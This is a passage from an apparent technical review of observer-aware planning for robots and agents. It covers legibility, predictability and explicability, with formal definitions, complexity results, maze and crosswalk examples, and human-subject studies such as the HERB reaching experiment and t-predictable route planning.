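*Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021) reports initial evidence that people find such behaviour easier to interpret. Solving these processes can be slow, though. *Guess what I'm doing* (2022) describes earlier extensions of legibility beyond robot motion as either limited to deterministic outcomes or requiring too much computation, and presents a method, PoL-MDP, that handles uncertainty with a manageable amount of computation.

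### One framework with different rewards

The same construction works for beliefs about things other than goals. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) defines an observer-aware MDP, in which the observer is uncertain about the agent's type, which can be a goal, an intention or a level of ability. The designer supplies a rule that derives the observer's belief from the agent's behaviour, along with a reward that depends on that belief, and different rewards produce behaviour with different properties.

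- For legibility, the reward is again minus the distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the true type.
- For explicability, the list of types includes an agent that acts at random. This is a version of the unknown-model hypothesis, M^0, and the reward is −b(M^0). The agent loses reward whenever its behaviour looks aimless.
- For predictability in the 2013 sense of matching expectation, the reward is simply the task's own reward, because the observer expects efficient behaviour.
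- For predictability in the sense of foreseeing the completion, the framework needs one type for every possible trajectory. The number of types then grows exponentially with the length of the task.

A designer can also make the agent demonstrate its ability. In a variant of the blocks task, the observer does not know whether the robot can handle the oddly shaped block R. The observer-aware policy picks up R and puts it down again before doing anything else.

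Miura and Zilberstein also apply the framework to a self-driving car that approaches a crosswalk. In one version, the observer is unsure whether the car has detected a pedestrian, and the most legible policy starts braking at once. In another, the observer is unsure whether the crosswalk is close to the pedestrian or far away. If it is far away, the most legible policy accelerates, because a car that had to stop soon would gain little by speeding up.

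Rewards for legibility and explicability can be combined. In a maze with goals A and B, a legible agent bound for A first detours south. An agent bound for A steps south with a probability of about 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for one bound for B, so an observer who starts undecided and sees the agent attempt this step will raise their belief in A to about 0.62. But the detour leads away from both goals, which makes the agent look more like one acting at random. When Miura and Zilberstein added the explicability reward, the detour became smaller.

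The framework is simpler than a full model of two agents who reason about each other, and that simplicity depends on five assumptions:

- the observer only watches and does not act on what the agent does;
- the agent knows how the observer interprets behaviour;
- the observer sees every state and action;
- the agent sees every state as well;
- the rewards depend only on the state, the action and the observer's belief.

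The crosswalk example fits the first assumption only loosely, since a real pedestrian reacts to the car. Miura and Zilberstein consider the simplification reasonable for planning because the car has to adapt to the pedestrian, not the reverse. Their later paper, *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024), lets the agent send explicit messages as well as signal through its actions.

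### How hard the problem is

Even with these assumptions, finding the best policy is hard. Miura and Zilberstein considered the problem of deciding whether any policy can reach a target value in a given number of steps. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete for an observer who uses Bayes' rule, provided that calculating the reward does not take too much memory. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Nobody knows a fast general algorithm for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

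An ordinary MDP is far easier to solve because its rewards depend only on the present state. In an observer-aware process, the reward can depend on everything the agent has done so far, since all of it shaped the observer's belief. The proof translates a logical formula into a decision process in which each step sets one variable to true or false, and it uses the observer's belief to record these values. If a variable is set to false, the observer's belief in a corresponding type drops to zero. The final reward depends on whether the remaining beliefs describe an assignment that makes the formula true, so finding a policy with full reward means solving the formula.

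The problem is still NP-hard even if every action has a certain outcome and the policy can depend only on the state of the world, so it has no fast general algorithm unless P = NP. By comparison, researchers believe that planning for two agents with nested beliefs about each other takes doubly exponential time.

In their experiments, Miura and Zilberstein compared an exact search method, AO*, with UCT, which estimates the value of actions from many random simulations. AO* failed to solve some of the maze and crosswalk problems within an hour and 2 gigabytes of memory. UCT improved on the ordinary policy in every task except explicability in the maze, where the ordinary policy was already the best. However, UCT doesn't guarantee the quality of its answer after a fixed number of simulations. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) presents two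 methods with guarantees. They divide the continuous range of beliefs into a grid, and the faster of the two performs about as well as the existing approach.

### Observers who see only part of what happens

In a warehouse, shelves and walls hide the robot for much of its route. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) therefore drops the assumption that the observer sees everything. At each step, the observer receives an observation o, which may be the agent's position or nothing. The agent still has full information and knows what the observer has seen.

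The observer's belief now covers whole states, including where the agent is and which goal it has. The update is

b′(s′) ∝ Σ_a O(o | a, s′) × Σ_s T(s, a, s′) × P(a | s) × b(s)

The inner sum runs over the states in which the agent may have been, and the outer sum over the actions it may have taken. O(o | a, s′) is the probability of observation o if the agent took action a and arrived in s′. The observer's belief in a goal is the sum of the probabilities of all states that contain that goal.

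An observer can also learn from not seeing the agent. If an agent heading for the middle goal would probably have appeared in a certain cell by now, its absence from that cell makes that goal less likely.

The quantity that the agent wants to convey can change from one step to the next, which the 2021 framework did not allow. It can be a goal that changes during the task, the agent's next action, or a fact about the world. In one of Lepers and colleagues' examples, an agent takes a longer hidden route and comes back into view at a spot it could have reached only through two doors, so the observer learns that both doors are unlocked.

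Lepers and colleagues solve such a problem by converting it into an ordinary MDP whose states are pairs of a world state and an observer's belief. They then adapt heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each pair. The algorithm simulates runs by choosing the action with the best upper bound and following the outcome where the bounds are furthest apart. It tightens the bounds along the way and stops when the gap at the starting pair falls below a set margin. Because the value can jump when the belief changes slightly, the algorithm does not infer a pair's value from similar pairs. The general problem remains PSPACE-complete under the same conditions as before.

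### The maze with one visible row

Lepers and colleagues tested the method on a grid with three possible goals, on the left, in the middle and on the right. The observer can see the agent only in row 5, which lies between the start and the goals, and when it reaches its actual goal. Columns are labelled with letters, and D5 is the visible cell straight ahead of the agent, while B5 is the leftmost one. The agent receives a penalty of 0.01 for each move and 1 for running into a wall.

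If its goal is the one on the left, an agent that maximises explicability goes straight to D5. This cell fits all three goals, so the observer remains unsure which one the agent has, but soon considers random behaviour unlikely. The agent then finishes as fast as possible.

An agent that maximises legibility avoids D5, because appearing there would slightly raise the belief in the middle goal. It goes to B5, disappears from view, and returns to B5 several times before going to the goal. Each appearance raises the belief in the left goal. Disappearing from B5 also raises it, since an agent bound for another goal might have moved along the visible row to C5.

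Repeating the signal helps because the rest of the route is long and hidden. Any doubt that remains when the agent leaves row 5 reduces its reward at every step until it arrives. In a smaller maze, where the goal is close to the visible row, the agent signals once and then goes straight to the goal.

The table gives the total reward for three policies. The legibility figures include the penalty for moves, while the explicability figures count only the belief reward. The "noisy policy" is the agent's behaviour under the observer's model.

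| Task | Observer-aware policy | Most efficient policy | Noisy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | −3.59 | −4.12 | −6.76 |
| Legibility, middle goal | −3.10 | −3.56 | −7.59 |
| Explicability, left goal | −1.05 | −1.51 | −3.09 |

For the left goal, the cost of moves alone was 0.15 under the legible policy and 0.13 under the most efficient one, so the signalling took about two extra moves. For the middle goal, the costs were 0.18 and 0.11, a difference of about eight moves.

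In another maze, the agent can choose between a short path and a longer one with more visible cells. It takes the short path if the observer always notices it in a visible cell, but takes the longer one if the observer notices it only half the time, because the longer path gives it more chances to be seen.

Lepers and colleagues did not show these movements to people. Their simulated observer treats each return to B5 as further evidence for the left goal. A person might instead conclude that the robot is lost, and the legibility reward does not penalise that.

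### Policies that signal without finishing

An agent that gains reward by returning to B5 could in principle keep doing so. Ordinary tasks avoid such loops by penalising every step. If each penalty is at least some fixed positive amount and the agent does not discount the future, a policy that may never reach the goal has an expected value of negative infinity, so the best policy always reaches the goal. Rewards for legibility, explicability and predictability do not meet this condition. Their highest value is zero, and an agent can get arbitrarily close to zero without reaching its goal.

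The problem appeared most clearly when Lepers and colleagues rewarded action predictability, meaning that the observer guesses the agent's next action correctly. The maze consisted mostly of hidden corridors around an open room. Crossing the room would have reduced the agent's reward, because many routes lead across it and the observer would often have guessed wrong. The agent instead went to a dead end and chose "down" forever. The observer was wrong about the agent's location but predicted "down" every time, so staying there did not reduce the agent's reward.

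The rewards for legibility became very small once the observer was almost certain of the goal, so the algorithm had trouble finding a policy that reached the goal.

The remedy is to add a task reward:

total reward = belief reward + λ × task reward

Without discounting, any positive λ gives an endless run an infinite total penalty. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, however, so a reward counts for 1% less with each step of delay. Wandering forever at a penalty of 0.01 per move then adds up to a total penalty of only 1, which a large enough belief reward could outweigh. Pushing against a wall forever adds up to a penalty of 100, so the agent in the dead end had a strong reason to leave. After Lepers and colleagues added the task reward, it crossed the room and reached its goal.

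In the maze, rewarding explicability led the agent to the goal without a separate task reward. The observer expects an agent with a goal to reach it quickly, so an agent that lingers starts to look random and loses reward. Rewarding state predictability, where the observer guesses the agent's next position, also did so there without a task reward, but earlier work by the same group had shown that it can fail to do so elsewhere.

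## Predictability: letting an observer foresee the next actions

Predictability concerns what an observer who already knows the agent's goal can foresee, whereas legibility is useful while the observer is unsure of the goal. Somebody who has asked a robot to clear five plates from a table knows its goal, but to help without getting in the way, they also have to know which plate it will take next. Researchers have defined predictability in two ways, and a behaviour can do well on one definition and badly on the other.

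### Matching what the observer expects

In the 2013 papers, predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that this observer expects the robot to keep a cost C low, and score a trajectory as

Predictability = exp(−C[trajectory])

Costs are positive, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Producing predictable motion is ordinary efficient motion planning, and the observer affects it only through the choice of C. Shi and colleagues still use the word to mean the lowest-cost path to a known goal.

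In the two-route example, the corridor scores exp(−6) = 0.0025 and the side passage exp(−8) = 0.0003. The scores are only comparable within one task. If the best route for another task had a cost of 20, it would score far below the side passage, although nobody would find it surprising.

### Leaving one way to finish

Under the later definition, a prefix is predictable if it leaves the observer with one likely completion. The book by Sreedharan and colleagues makes the score inversely proportional to the number of completions possible in the observer's model. In the two-route example, an observer guessing among the corridor's three routes to B is right one time in three, but is always right after the side passage.

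Counting treats all completions alike, however. Suppose a prefix leaves two ways to finish, at costs of 2 and 7. Each counts for one half, although few people would expect the robot to pick the expensive one. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, instead use the probability that the observer assigns to the completion the agent has in mind. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, the cheaper completion then gets 0.993. An observer who considers several models M of the agent averages over them:

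P(completion | prefix) = Σ P(completion | prefix, M) × P(M | prefix)

The weight on each model should be the observer's updated belief, as used here, because the observer has already seen the prefix. The published formula uses the prior, P(M), instead.

The 2013 definition, which is close to explicability, agrees with the later one only before the robot moves. Chakraborti and colleagues note that, at that point, a predictable plan has to be one of the plans the observer expects. After the first step, behaviour can meet either definition without meeting the other. The table shows this for an observer who knows that the goal is B, counting the corridor's three variants as separate plans.

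| Measure | One corridor variant | Side passage |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 score, exp(−C) | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |
| Probability of the plan before the robot moves | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Completions left after the fork | 3 | 1 |
| Probability of the actual completion after the fork | 0.33 | 1 |

An observer expects the agent to take the corridor but can't tell which actions will follow, whereas the side passage is a surprise that makes the remaining actions predictable. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate both cases on a grid. In the first example, several equally short paths lead to the goal and an observer would accept any of them, but only one has a single completion after the first step. In the second, the robot with the protruding arm takes a detour that puzzles the observer, who can nevertheless predict the rest of it once it has begun.

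Predictability and explicability can also improve together. When Zhang and colleagues generated more predictable task plans, the plans became more explicable too, as the researchers had expected from their definitions of the two measures.

### The 2013 experiment

The formulas for legibility and for predictability in the 2013 sense imply that a movement can become more legible by becoming less predictable, or the reverse. Dragan and colleagues tested whether this also happens with human observers, in a study with 432 participants recruited on Mechanical Turk. Dragan and Srinivasa's 2014 article reports the results in full.

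Three characters reached for the right-hand one of two objects that stood close together: a dot, a person, and HERB, a robot with two arms on a mobile base. The videos left out the person's head so that viewers could not follow the gaze. Each character had one trajectory that scored higher for predictability and another that scored higher for legibility, which swung out to the right. HERB's first trajectory scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility, and its second scored 0.42 and 0.67. HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements were the same in both videos.

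Three groups of participants, one per character, judged predictability. They saw the character in its starting position, imagined how it would reach the goal and drew the path, so that they formed an expectation before watching the videos. They then watched both videos and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched what they had imagined. Another six groups judged legibility. Each participant in these groups saw one video, and the researchers scored the guesses for speed and correctness, as in the trust-region study.

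| Measure | Predictable trajectory | Legible trajectory | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with expectation, 1 to 7 | 0.8 points higher | | p < 0.001 |
| Speed and correctness of goal guesses | 5.73 | 6.75 | p = 0.019 |

Guessing at random moments would have scored 2.5 on the second measure, so participants were clearly paying attention. Both differences are in the direction the formulas imply, but they are small. The published effect size (η²) is 0.02 for each, so the choice of trajectory accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. For the ratings, the published test statistic (F = 21.88 with 310 degrees of freedom) would fit a value nearer 6% in a plain factorial analysis, which would still leave most of the variation unexplained.

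The results also differed by character, which the average does not show. The predictable trajectory matched expectations better for the dot (p < 0.001), but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa write that it also matched better for the person, but they report a p-value of 0.28, which would not be significant. This may be a typo for 0.028, which would fit the text, but they give no test statistic to check it against. The result for the person is therefore less secure than the one for the dot.

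The legible trajectory improved goal guesses for the three characters combined. Dragan and Srinivasa describe the improvement as weaker for the person, because participants who watched the person answered correctly but later. They suggest that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slight oddity makes them hesitate. This explanation is a guess, since the analysis found no significant difference between characters on this measure.

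### What people expected of HERB

The drawings show that participants did not consistently expect HERB to reach in a straight line, as the cost function assumes. They mostly drew a straight line to the object for the dot and the person, but for HERB some drew straight lines and others drew curves that looked like the legible trajectory. HERB's legible reach matched people's expectations at least as well as the reach designed to be predictable.

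Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five people without a technical background how they thought HERB would reach for the object, which was a bottle, and why. They got five different answers:

- HERB's hand is so big that it would knock over the other object on a direct path, so it would come from the right.
- HERB would come from the right because a robot would be more careful than a human.
- HERB isn't flexible enough for a natural reach and would move one joint at a time, along two straight lines that meet at a point on the right.
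- HERB would take the bottle from above, because this suits its hand better.
- HERB would push against the other object and use it as a prop.

Three of the five expected a path from the right, the same direction as the legible trajectory. They based this on what HERB's body could do and how cautious it would be, not on signalling.

The formula exp(−C) therefore measures predictability only if C is the cost that the particular observer has in mind. The legibility formula depends on the same C, yet HERB's legible reach still helped people identify the goal. This is probably because moving away from the wrong object is evidence for the right one under many cost functions, whereas matching an observer's expectation requires knowing it.

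More than a decade later, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) still calls the assumption of a shared cost restrictive and proposes to do without it. A person demonstrates the motion they would choose or endorse for a task, and the robot treats the demonstrations as samples of what this person finds predictable. The person's corrections while the robot is moving refine the estimate. This addresses differences between observers, but people do not always expect the motion they would choose. For example, the interviewee who thought HERB would move one joint at a time might well have demonstrated a smooth reach. Chakraborti and colleagues raise a similar worry that, in experiments on task plans, people asked what they expect may instead say what they prefer.

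### Choosing the first actions to reveal the rest

The later definition leads to a different kind of planner. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, consider a robot whose observer knows the goal and has seen the first t actions of a plan. The plan's t-predictability is the probability that the observer now correctly infers all the remaining actions:

P_t(plan) = P(remaining actions | start, goal, first t actions)

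A t-predictable planner picks the plan with the highest value among those that reach the goal. With t = 0, the observer has seen nothing, and the planner picks the most efficient plan, which is also the most predictable one in the 2013 sense.

In their main example, a robot has to visit five targets in any order. The shortest route begins at target 5. This makes target 4 an obvious next stop, but several orders of targets 1, 2 and 3 remain plausible. Beginning at target 1 makes the route somewhat longer, but people can then be fairly sure that the robot will continue with 2, 3, 4 and 5.

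Besides the observer's knowledge of the goal, t-predictability and legibility differ in what the planner can choose. A legible robot's planner looks for a beginning that conveys a fixed goal, while a t-predictable robot's planner chooses the ending as well, looking for one that is easy to convey and a beginning that conveys it. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a household robot picking up a knife in a kitchen. Legible behaviour helps a person see that its goal is to slice vegetables, and t-predictable behaviour helps the person foresee the order in which it will slice them.

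The observer in their model assumes noisy rationality. If the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, the objective becomes

P_t(plan) = exp(−β × cost of the remaining actions) / Σ exp(−β × cost of each possible remainder)

where the sum covers every way to finish from the state the robot has reached. The cost of the first t actions appears in both the numerator and the denominator before this step, so it cancels. The planner consequently has no reason to keep the first t actions short or sensible. It cares only about where they lead.

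In the two-route example, the 1-predictable planner picks the side passage, which scores 1, over the corridor, which scores 0.33. If the long loop, with a cost of 20, also had only one way to continue past the fork, it would score 1 too, and the planner would rank it equally with the side passage. With t = 2, the planner can choose its first two actions without penalty. In one of the plans that Fisac and colleagues show, the first move looks irrational, but after the second move the rest of the plan is as clear as it can be.

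The same idea works for continuous motion. The planner looks for a point from which the best remaining path is much better than neighbouring paths. Fisac and colleagues measure this with the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the cost around the best remaining path, and choose the point at time t where det(H) is largest. A large determinant means that small departures from the path raise the cost sharply, so the observer has little doubt about the rest. The robot therefore chooses a narrow passage over a wide one.

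### Finding such plans

Summing over the remainders takes the most computation, because five remaining targets can come in 120 orders and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The weight of a remainder falls exponentially with its cost, so the high-cost ones add almost nothing to the sum. Fisac and colleagues therefore include only the l lowest-cost remainders.

They find these with branch and bound, a search method that divides the possible orders into groups and calculates a minimum cost for each group. It discards any group whose minimum is higher than the costs of the l best orders found so far, and divides the others further until only l orders remain. The number of steps grows roughly as l × n³ × 2ⁿ, where n is the number of remaining actions. For twenty actions and small l, this is billions of steps, while trying every order would take billions of billions. The paper gives n² for trying every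 order, but this is presumably a misprint, since the number of orders grows as n!.

On 270 random layouts, the approximate method chose the same plan as the exact one 242 times for t = 1 and 263 times for t = 2. When the plans differed, the approximate method's plan had 99% of the best possible t-predictability on average, and 89.5% in the worst case.

### People guessing the rest of a route

Fisac and colleagues tested the plans in an online experiment with 242 people, 200 of whom passed the attention checks. Participants first practised finding short routes through a set of targets. They then watched three robots with different colours and planners. One took the most efficient route, one was 1-predictable and one was 2-predictable. The robot paused after zero, one or two targets, depending on the participant's group, and participants clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected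 the robot to visit them. The researchers chose the 15 layouts, each with five or six targets, for their large theoretical gains, so the benefit on a random layout would probably be smaller.

The model's probability of a correct guess correlated with people's actual success rate at 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.91). Fisac and colleagues had set β to 1 in advance rather than fitting it to the answers. They compared the planners by counting the changes needed to turn a participant's guess into the robot's real sequence.

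| Targets seen | Best guesses with | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Efficient robot | better than both others, p < 0.001 |
| 1 | 1-predictable robot | better than both others, p < 0.001 |
| 2 | 2-predictable robot | better than the efficient robot, p < 0.001; not significantly better than the 1-predictable one, p = 0.56 |

The p-value of 0.56 is much higher than the 0.07 or so that a t value of 1.85 would give on its own. This could be a misprint or the result of correcting for a large number of comparisons, which raises p-values. The difference isn't significant either way, and the experiment gives no firm evidence that planning for two observed actions is better than planning for one.

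With the efficient robot, seeing a second target did not significantly improve people's guesses. One participant who had seen at least one target compared this robot to "a dysfunctional computer". Finding the shortest route through six targets is hard, so the optimal route can look arbitrary to someone who cannot work it out. As with HERB, the most efficient plan was not the one people expected, but for a different reason. These participants knew what the robot was minimising but could not do the calculation.

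Every nine trials, participants said which robot they preferred to work with. Those who saw no targets in advance chose the efficient robot, and those who saw one chose the 1-predictable robot. In a final ranking, however, the preference for the 1-predictable robot among those who saw one target was no longer significant (p = 0.27). People who saw two targets liked the 1-predictable and 2-predictable robots about equally, and both better than the efficient one. Some of them found the 2-predictable robot easy to predict, while others complained about its "weird starting points". Those who saw fewer than two targets had to guess actions that the planner had not tried to make predictable. They strongly disliked the 2-predictable robot, and one wrote that it seemed to be trying to trip them up on purpose.

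### Working alongside a predictable robot

In a second study, 14 people from the Berkeley campus had to act on their predictions. A wheeled robot drove to five targets on the floor and switched them off. After the first two, each remaining target had a sensor that would catch the robot unless the participant first disabled the sensor by steering a small ball-shaped robot into it with a smartphone. This meant participants had to foresee the robot's third, fourth and fifth stops. Each person did four trials with an efficient planner and four with a 1-predictable one, in an order that varied between people. The four layouts included some on which online participants had guessed better with the efficient robot, which makes the comparison fairer than if every layout had favoured the 1-predictable one.

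Participants completed more trials successfully with the 1-predictable robot (p < 0.001) and more often disabled the sensors in the right order (p < 0.01). Twelve of the 14 preferred to work with it, and they rated the collaboration 0.87 points higher on the questionnaire's scale. The sample is small, but success, order and preference all favoured the 1-predictable robot, and success depended on what people did rather than what they said. However, the setting suits the method unusually well, because any order of targets was allowed, a detour only added some driving, and a wrong guess about the order could end the trial.

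Fisac and colleagues leave open how to choose t. An observer may try to predict the remaining actions after seeing one action or after seeing four, and a plan designed for one moment can be confusing at another. They suggest maximising a weighted combination of several values of t. In the two-route example, with weight w on t = 0 and the rest on t = 1, the side passage is the better choice if w is below about 0.71. Above that, the other route is better, because the surprise of turning into the side passage outweighs how predictable the later actions become. The threshold depends on β, which Fisac and colleagues expect to be lower for harder tasks and suggest estimating from people's guesses.

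## Explicability: doing what the observer expects

In the two-route example, the corridor has so far been both the robot's lowest-cost route and the one the observer expects, because the robot and the observer use the same costs. When M^R and M_h^R differ, the robot's best plan can look wrong even to an observer who knows its goal. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an autonomous car that changes lanes in sharp, precisely calculated moves. These moves may be optimal for a car that senses and steers better than a person, but a passenger who assumes it has a human driver's abilities may find them reckless.

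Suppose the robot in the two-route example has an arm that scrapes the corridor wall. This raises the cost of the corridor to 9, while the cost of the side passage stays at 8. The observer has not thought about the arm and still believes the costs are 6 and 8, so expects the robot to take the corridor, which is now the worse route by 1 unit.

An explicable planner weighs the robot's cost against the observer's surprise. Zhang and colleagues state the problem as finding the plan that minimises

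cost(plan) + α × distance(plan, expected plan)

The cost comes from M^R and the expected plan from M_h^R. α sets how much extra cost the robot should accept to avoid surprising the observer. If the distance is the extra cost that the observer sees in a plan, it is 0 for the corridor and 2 for the side passage. The totals are then 9 and 8 + 2α, so the robot takes the corridor if α is above 0.5. Other distance measures can lead to a different choice.

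### Labelling actions with tasks

Zhang and colleagues assume that people understand a plan by connecting its actions with tasks. For instance, somebody who watches a series of small arm movements sees a robot picking up a cup. Motion alone isn't enough to make this connection. They point out that a robot can carry a cup or a knife along exactly the same path, and people will interpret the two very differently.

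In their method, a person gives each action a label, which names one or more tasks from a fixed list. The label stays empty if the action seems to serve none of them. The score they use is the share of actions with a label:

explicability = actions with a non-empty label / all actions

If two actions out of ten baffle the observer, the plan scores 0.8. Zhang and colleagues think a planner is unlikely to raise the score by padding the plan with harmless extra actions, because people label an action in its context and would not keep finding a purpose for redundant ones.

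Chakraborti and colleagues object that an observer can name the task an action serves without having expected the action. An example from Zhang and colleagues supports this objection. A rover has to put a box into a storage area and observe two locations. It drives to a box and loads it. The storage area is close by, so the observer expects the rover to store the box next, but it drives towards one of the locations instead. The observer predicted wrongly but can still label the move "observe", so the move counts as explicable. The observer leaves an action without a label only when the rover turns straight back.

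Labelling therefore measures whether people can find a purpose for an action after seeing it. This may be enough for a bystander who only wants to know that the robot is working properly, but it doesn't show that they expected the action. Zhang and colleagues record forecasts too, but count them under predictability. The observer adds a second label for the task they think will come next, and the predictability score is roughly the share of actions for which this forecast is right. The rover's detour lowers this score and leaves the explicability score unchanged.

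### Distance from an expected plan

The alternative is to compare the robot's plan directly with the plans the observer expects, which are usually taken to be the lowest-cost plans in M_h^R. Sreedharan and colleagues define explicability by the distance D to the nearest of these. The smaller the distance, the more explicable the plan:

inexplicability(plan) = min D(plan, expected plan)

The minimum runs over all expected plans, so the robot's plan only has to be close to one of them. Kulkarni and colleagues use three distances from earlier planning research, each between 0 and 1.

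- **Action distance** compares the sets of actions in the two plans. It is 1 minus the number of actions that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in at least one.
- **Causal-link distance** applies the same formula to causal links. A link consists of an action, a fact that the action makes true, and the next action, which needs that fact as a precondition.
- **State distance** compares the states that the two plans pass through, step by step.

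If the longer plan has n steps and the shorter one n′, the state distance is

D_S = (1/n) × [Σ d(s_k, s′_k) + n − n′]

The sum covers the first n′ steps, and d is 1 minus the ratio of the number of facts true in both states to the number true in at least one. Each step without a counterpart in the shorter plan counts as completely different.

A lane change shows how much the choice of distance matters. In the car model that Kulkarni and colleagues use, a car changes lanes in three sideways moves. People expect it to switch on the indicator first, so a plan that indicates only after the three moves is inexplicable. Yet the action distance between the two plans is 0, because they contain the same actions and this distance ignores order. If the states record only the car's position and whether the indicator is on, the state distance is 0.75, because the two plans reach the same state only at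 the last of the four steps.

A different measure uses only costs. Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, define the distance as

D = exp(|cost of plan − cost of expected plan|)

with both costs taken from M_h^R. If the plan would fail in M_h^R, the distance is infinite. All expected plans have the same cost here, so there is no need to search for the nearest one. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a cost difference is only suitable if the designer knows the observer's cost function and the observer cares about nothing else. The late indicator illustrates the problem. With equal costs for all actions, both lane changes cost the same, and the measure misses the difference unless M_h^R makes the indicator a precondition for changing lanes.

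Explicability can also be yes-or-no. For Fisac and colleagues, behaviour is explicable if some remainder of the plan reaches the goal. Chakraborti and colleagues similarly require the behaviour to have a completion in the observer's model, but their observer may accept only optimal plans. They also mention a stricter version for a pessimistic observer, in which every possible completion has to be explicable. If nobody knows the observer's model exactly, they treat explicability as a matter of degree.

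The table applies these measures to the scraping robot, assuming that the two routes share no actions and that the observer knows the goal is B and can see that both routes lead there.

| Measure | Corridor | Side passage |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's own cost | 9 | 8 |
| Share of actions with a label | 1 | 1 |
| Action distance from the nearest expected plan | 0 | 1 |
| Exponential cost difference | 1 | 7.4 |
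| Some completion reaches B | yes | yes |
| Some completion is optimal for the observer | yes | no |

With the action distance, the robot takes the corridor only if α is above 1. With the exponential cost difference, it takes the corridor if α is above about 0.16. With labels, it always takes the side passage, because both routes score the same. A value of α can therefore be interpreted only together with the distance it multiplies.

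### Planning when the observer's model is known

Kulkarni and colleagues point out that even if a designer knows M_h^R, the best plan in that model may be impossible for the robot to carry out, or far too inefficient. M_h^R can guide the search for a plan, but the plan has to work in M^R.

Designers can sometimes write M_h^R down, because a factory or a household often has clear norms for how to do a task. Sreedharan and colleagues add that in urban search and rescue, the robot and the person may start with the same model, and their models may diverge as the robot's sensors collect information that the person lacks.

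In a 2020 paper, Kulkarni and colleagues handle the exponential cost difference by merging both models into one planning problem. The merged problem has two copies of every fact, one for what is true for the robot and one for what the observer believes. The robot can take an action only if its preconditions hold in both copies, and the action then changes both. An ordinary planner looks for the lowest-cost plan. Any plan it finds works in both models, and no other such plan comes closer to the observer's optimum, so it is the most explicable plan.

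The method needs no special search algorithm, but it assumes that every action costs one unit in both models. This assumption does not hold in the two-route example. The merged problem uses the observer's costs, so the planner would choose the corridor however badly the arm scraped the wall. If no plan works in both models, the merged problem has no solution, and the robot needs another approach, such as an explanation.

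For the other distances, Kulkarni and colleagues developed reconciliation search, which builds plans action by action:

1. The algorithm takes the partial plan with the best predicted explicability. To predict it, the algorithm compares the partial plan with a plan that leads to the same state in M_h^R.
2. If the partial plan already reaches the goal, the algorithm stores it as a solution.
3. Whether or not the partial plan reaches the goal, the algorithm extends it by each possible next action and discards any extension that exceeds a fixed cost limit.
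4. It repeats these steps until it has no partial plans left.

The search has to continue after the first solution because a plan's score can fall or rise as the plan grows. Suppose a car turns left into a parking space, parks and then switches on its left indicator. The first two actions make sense to other drivers, so the partial plan scores 2/2, but the pointless signal lowers the score to 2/3. A plan that begins with an odd action followed by two expected ones scores 0, then 1/2, then 2/3. A search that always followed the best score so far and stopped at the first solution could accept the parking plan and miss a better one that started badly. In the worst case, the algorithm has to go through every plan that stays within the cost limit and never returns to an earlier state.

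Chakraborti and colleagues describe a second reason why scores change. The observer may reinterpret earlier actions, either because they are an imperfect planner or because later actions change their idea of the robot. An action that looked pointless can make sense in hindsight.

### Learning from labels

When nobody can write down M_h^R, the robot has to learn from people's judgements. Zhang and colleagues skip the observer's model altogether and learn the labels. They use a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels a whole sequence at once, so that the label of one action can depend on the label of the action before it:

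P(labels | plan) = (1/Z) × ∏ Φ(features, labels)

Each factor Φ measures how well a small group of neighbouring labels and features fit together, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action's features are its description and the facts that hold after it.

The trained model can rank finished plans or guide the planner. In the second case, the planner extends each partial plan to the goal with a rough plan that ignores how actions can undo each other's effects. The model labels the whole sequence, and the planner combines the predicted explicability with its usual cost estimate. Reconciliation search, in contrast, judges a partial plan only by the actions it already contains.

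Zhang and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data from the rover domain. They gave the rover extra places to visit that the observer didn't know about, which made it seem to wander. They used a fixed rule instead of human labellers. An action got no label if it failed to shorten the remaining route to the goal the observer knew, or if it fitted two tasks equally well. After 1,000 training examples, the predicted scores were mostly between 50% and 150% of the true ones. That is a wide margin, since a true score of 0.6 could be predicted as anything from 0.3 to 0.9.

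The predictions were still accurate enough to compare plans. The plan the model chose from a set of 20 was significantly more explicable than a random pick, except when the rover had at most one hidden goal. However, random choice is a weak baseline, and the labels followed a consistent rule, while people may not label plans as consistently.

### Learning a distance from ratings

Kulkarni and colleagues also learn from people's judgements, but they keep an explicit model of what the observer expects and learn only how a plan's distances from the expected plan relate to people's ratings. For each robot plan, they find the expected plan with the smallest combined distance and record the three distances that make it up. People mark each action in the robot's plan as explicable or not, and the researchers train a regression model to predict the share of explicable actions from the distances.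 Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the nearest expected plan is only a substitute for the plan a person had in mind, which nobody knows.

The best regression model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It accounted for 90% of the variation in ratings for an autonomous car and 75% for a delivery robot, compared with 54% and 31% for ridge regression, a linear method. Kulkarni and colleagues describe these figures as goodness of fit. They are weak evidence of how well the model would predict ratings of new plans, because a random forest can match its training data very closely and there were only 159 training samples for the car and 40 for the robot.

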